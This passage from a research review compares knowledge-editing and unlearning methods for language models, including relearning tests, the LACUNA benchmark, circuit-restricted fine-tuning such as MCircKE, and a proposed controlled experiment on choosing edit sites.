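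To find out whether the edited models still contained the old facts, Guo and colleagues retrained them on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. If an edit only hides the facts, relearning some of them may bring back the rest. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup layers. The test was uninformative on the other editing tasks because relearning was either too easy or too hard, whichever part of the model the researchers had edited.

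Their classifiers could also still identify the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers after edits guided by causal tracing, but did much worse after fact-lookup edits. This is weaker evidence than the relearning test, because the researchers had used the same kind of classifier to choose the fact-lookup layers. They also trained random components, random MLP layers, all MLP layers and the whole model, and report the same conclusions. The advantage therefore seems to come from the particular layers, not just from training fewer parameters or avoiding attention.

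In an attribution graph, a feature's influence measures its effect on the final answer, so choosing the most influential features has the weakness that Guo and colleagues describe. SCAN restricts the choice to features at the subject's last token, which brings it closer to fact lookup. But SCAN leaves the original weights unchanged, so it can't make the old fact harder to recover. A researcher could fine-tune the MLP layers where these features cluster and repeat the relearning test.

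### A model with known storage sites

Guo and colleagues had to infer where the facts were, but Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, chose the locations before training their models. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of 1,200 invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding a few parts of the model. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

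The researchers then used three existing methods to try to make the models forget people from three of the groups, and checked which weights each method changed. They measured the probability that a random weight from the forgotten groups' share ranks above a random other weight, so 0.5 is chance. In the smaller model, the best method reached 0.515 on email addresses. That method was almost as effective at stopping the model from giving the addresses as a version given the location of the right weights, so good scores on a model's answers don't show that a method found the stored information.

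The version given the right weights to edit scored 0.915. Although its training objective was simple, it removed the most targeted information and retained what it was supposed to retain about other people. Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on other personal data and prompted it 200 times about each forgotten person. The version given the right weights leaked the fewest email addresses. For phone numbers and driver's licenses, the best of the existing methods resisted this attack equally well.

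These results support the idea that knowing where information is truly located helps to erase it permanently, but they don't show that researchers can find that location. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge in an ordinary model may not be concentrated anywhere. They also cite work by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which success at unlearning did not depend on targeting the parameters that localization methods select.

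The test puts methods that select whole layers at a disadvantage because each group's weights are scattered at random through the model, so every large component contains about the same share of them. Facts learned in ordinary training may be less scattered. The main comparison also lacks a control that applies the informed version's objective to an equally large random set of weights, which would separate the benefit of choosing the right location from the benefit of changing fewer weights. None of the three existing methods uses circuits.

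### Whether changing fewer parts does less damage

The damage an edit does depends on how active the changed features are on other prompts and how large the changes are, so an edit that changes fewer parts does not necessarily do less damage.

Suppose an edit has to add the vector $v$ at "Tower", where ten features each have an activation of 1. If the edit uses one feature, that feature must supply all of $v$. Any other prompt that activates it equally receives the full change, and the model will probably answer that prompt incorrectly. If the edit uses all ten, each supplies a tenth, and a prompt that activates only one of them receives $v/10$, which may be too little to change the answer. Spreading the edit over more features therefore affects more prompts but changes each one less. So an editor that uses fewer features can do more damage, especially if those features also respond to other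 subjects.

On GPT-J, FiNE's narrow edits preserved other facts about the subject far better than ROME's edits did, but they reduced the model's fluency more. The fluency score, which falls when the model's text becomes repetitive, was 612 for the unedited model, 600 after ROME's edits and 546 after FiNE's.

The best layer to edit also depends on which kind of damage one measures. Hase and colleagues had the unedited GPT-J continue sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is a" and measured how much less probable these continuations became after an edit. By this measure, editing later layers was generally better, while scores for the edit prompt, rephrasings and neighboring subjects were mostly better when earlier layers were edited.

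Guo and colleagues found that the location of an edit matters even when the amount of change is equal. They trained masks that set selected weights to zero and left the rest unchanged, then compared masks of equal size. Masks in the fact-lookup layers were consistently more robust. This is a reason to choose sites carefully, but not to use as few as possible.

### Training only inside a circuit

Two studies restricted fine-tuning to a circuit and reached opposite conclusions, though neither used transcoders.

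In *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) found circuits in GPT-2 by learning a mask over its weights. They trained the mask to keep as few weights as possible while still giving the same answers as the full model on a classification task. They then fine-tuned either the circuit or the remaining weights on 198 false statements such as "A British Shorthair is a kind of dog".

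The circuit was much harder to edit than the rest of the model. When the circuit contained half of the weights, editing it gave the new answer a median negative log-probability of 7.78, or a probability of about 0.04%. Editing the other half gave 0.0126, or about 99%. Random halves of the model did not differ this way, and training the full model worked best. Ge and colleagues suggest that circuits rich in knowledge are harder to change.

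The experiment doesn't test the premise that changing the circuit is enough, although the result seems to contradict it. The researchers set all weights outside the selected part to zero, so they were training half a model, not editing part of a working one. A circuit from a grammar task was also harder to edit than the rest of the model, so the difficulty can't come only from stored facts about cats. The circuits also included an unusually large share of the normalization parameters. The smallest circuits contained 37% of them, compared with 4–5% of the attention and MLP weights.

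Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, a preprint, kept the whole model running and trained only the modules inside a circuit. Their editor, MCircKE, is meant for questions that use the edited fact as one step in a chain. It starts with a pair of prompts, such as one that asks for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country and the same prompt about Lionel Messi. It gives each connection $e$ between attention heads and MLP layers the score

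$$\Delta_e \cdot \bar{g}_e$$

where $\Delta_e$ is the difference between what the connection carries on the first prompt and on the second, and $\bar{g}_e$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to what it carries. The gradient is an average over five points on the way from the second prompt to the first, because a gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for an important connection. MCircKE keeps the connections with the largest scores, 4,000 of them in GPT-2 Large and 10,000 in GPT-2 XL. It then trains LoRA matrices only for the modules that these connect.

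The main competing method is CaKE, which Yao, Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It generates multi-step questions that use the new fact and fine-tunes the model on them, without selecting sites to edit. The table gives accuracy on chains of two to four steps and on the edited facts.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL, chains | GPT-2 XL, single facts | GPT-J, chains | GPT-J, single facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
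| ROME | 12.5% | 61.5% | 23.2% | 52.5% |
| LoRA without a circuit | 25.6% | 52.9% | 9.8% | 47.6% |
| CaKE | 40.5% | 76.7% | 56.3% | 85.3% |
| MCircKE | 49.0% | 73.9% | 59.3% | 85.2% |

MCircKE beat unrestricted LoRA by a wide margin, and it beat CaKE on chains without CaKE's extra training questions. Adding questions of that kind to MCircKE on GPT-2 XL hardly changed its accuracy on chains (49.4%) but raised its accuracy on single facts to 77.4%. Since both methods then used the same kind of generated questions, MCircKE's lead of almost nine points over CaKE on chains is good evidence that restricting the training to a circuit helps.

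However, MCircKE uses information that the other editors lack. It finds the circuit on a prompt that combines the steps of the chain, and the test questions involve such chains. Someone who edits a model's fact about who a country's head of state is usually doesn't know which later questions will depend on it. A fairer test would use one chain to find the circuit and other chains to evaluate the edit.

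Zhao and colleagues also compared circuits with other choices of what to train, using 1,000 cases and GPT-2 Large:

| What they trained | Single facts | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| Modules in the circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| All modules | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| All MLP layers | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Modules on random connections | 26.4% | 15.1% |

A circuit of transcoder features can identify sites only in MLP layers, but here the model used a new fact in later steps much better when training could also change attention. SCAN and TCPE may share this limitation.

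The result for random connections is hard to interpret as evidence for the circuit because the researchers matched the number of connections, while the training changes modules. They describe a graph of about 2,900 modules for GPT-2 Large, so 4,000 connections drawn at random should involve most of them. Training those modules should then give results similar to training all of them. Instead, accuracy on single facts was less than half as high, so the control must have differed in some other way. Matching the number and type of modules would make the result clearer.

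Another useful control would train each fact in a circuit found for a different fact. Zhao and colleagues compared 200 circuits and found that they overlapped far more than random sets of the same size. If another fact's circuit worked just as well, the benefit would come from modules that are useful for chains in general, and locating the individual fact would be unnecessary.

Accuracy also rose with the number of connections kept in the graph, leveling off after about 2,000. With only 100 to 300 connections, GPT-2 Large still answered about 62% of single-fact questions correctly, but accuracy on four-step chains fell to about 25%. A small circuit may therefore be enough to change an answer but too small for the model to use the new fact elsewhere, which is another reason not to minimize the number of edit sites.

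The researchers tested for damage with two benchmarks of general knowledge, and MCircKE changed the scores by at most 0.24 points. These benchmarks don't measure whether an edit disturbed other facts about the same person or country. The researchers also tested only one edit at a time.

### An experiment that would isolate the choice of sites

None of these studies compares transcoder circuits with simpler ways to choose edit sites while holding everything else constant. A suitable experiment could use Gemma 2 2B with per-layer transcoders. It would make every edit as SCAN does, by training a change to the output vectors of selected features. It would edit one fact at a time and use no gate, so that differences in when an edit applies could not affect the result.

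The first part would fix the layer and token position, for example the middle layers at "Tower", and give every rule the same number of features in each layer:

| Rule | Features selected for the edit from Paris to Rome |
|---|---|
| Circuit | those with the most influence on "Paris" in the attribution graph |
| Direct effect | those with the largest direct edge to "Paris" |
| Activation | the most active ones |
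| Chance | a random choice among the active ones |
| Another fact's circuit | those with the most influence when the question is who designed the tower |

The random features can affect the answer only if they are active. The last rule tests whether the graph identifies the tower's location or only the tower. If features from the circuit for the tower's designer work equally well, the graph identifies only the tower.

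A gradient rule belongs in a second part, where each rule also determines which layers and positions to edit, because ranking features by gradient size within one layer and position gives the same order as ranking them by activation. The two rankings can differ only across layers or positions. The second part would also show whether a graph is more useful for choosing a layer than for choosing features within it.

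Using the same number of features for each edit isn't enough for a fair comparison, because a weaker edit usually has better locality. The researchers should train each edit until "Rome" reaches the same probability, say 90%, and report how large the change had to be. They should also tune each rule's settings on facts that aren't in the final test.

The choice of test prompts matters as much as the controls. Success on the edit prompt will be near 100% for every rule, as it was for ROME in GPT-J, so it won't help compare them. Prompts that begin with "The Eiffel Tower" are also of little use in the first part, because all five rules would add nearly the same vector at "Tower" as on the edit prompt. The rules can differ only where other words come before the subject, as in "The designer of the Eiffel Tower was", or where the subject is different. The test set therefore needs many such prompts,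 along with multiple-choice questions and chains.

With 1,000 edits and one test prompt of each kind per edit, a locality score of 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a five-point difference between two rules would be clear but a one-point difference would not. At 30 seconds per graph, building one graph for each edit would take about eight hours, and building the designer's circuits would take about another eight. Repeating the experiment with a second transcoder for the same model would show whether any advantage comes from the circuit or from one particular set of features.
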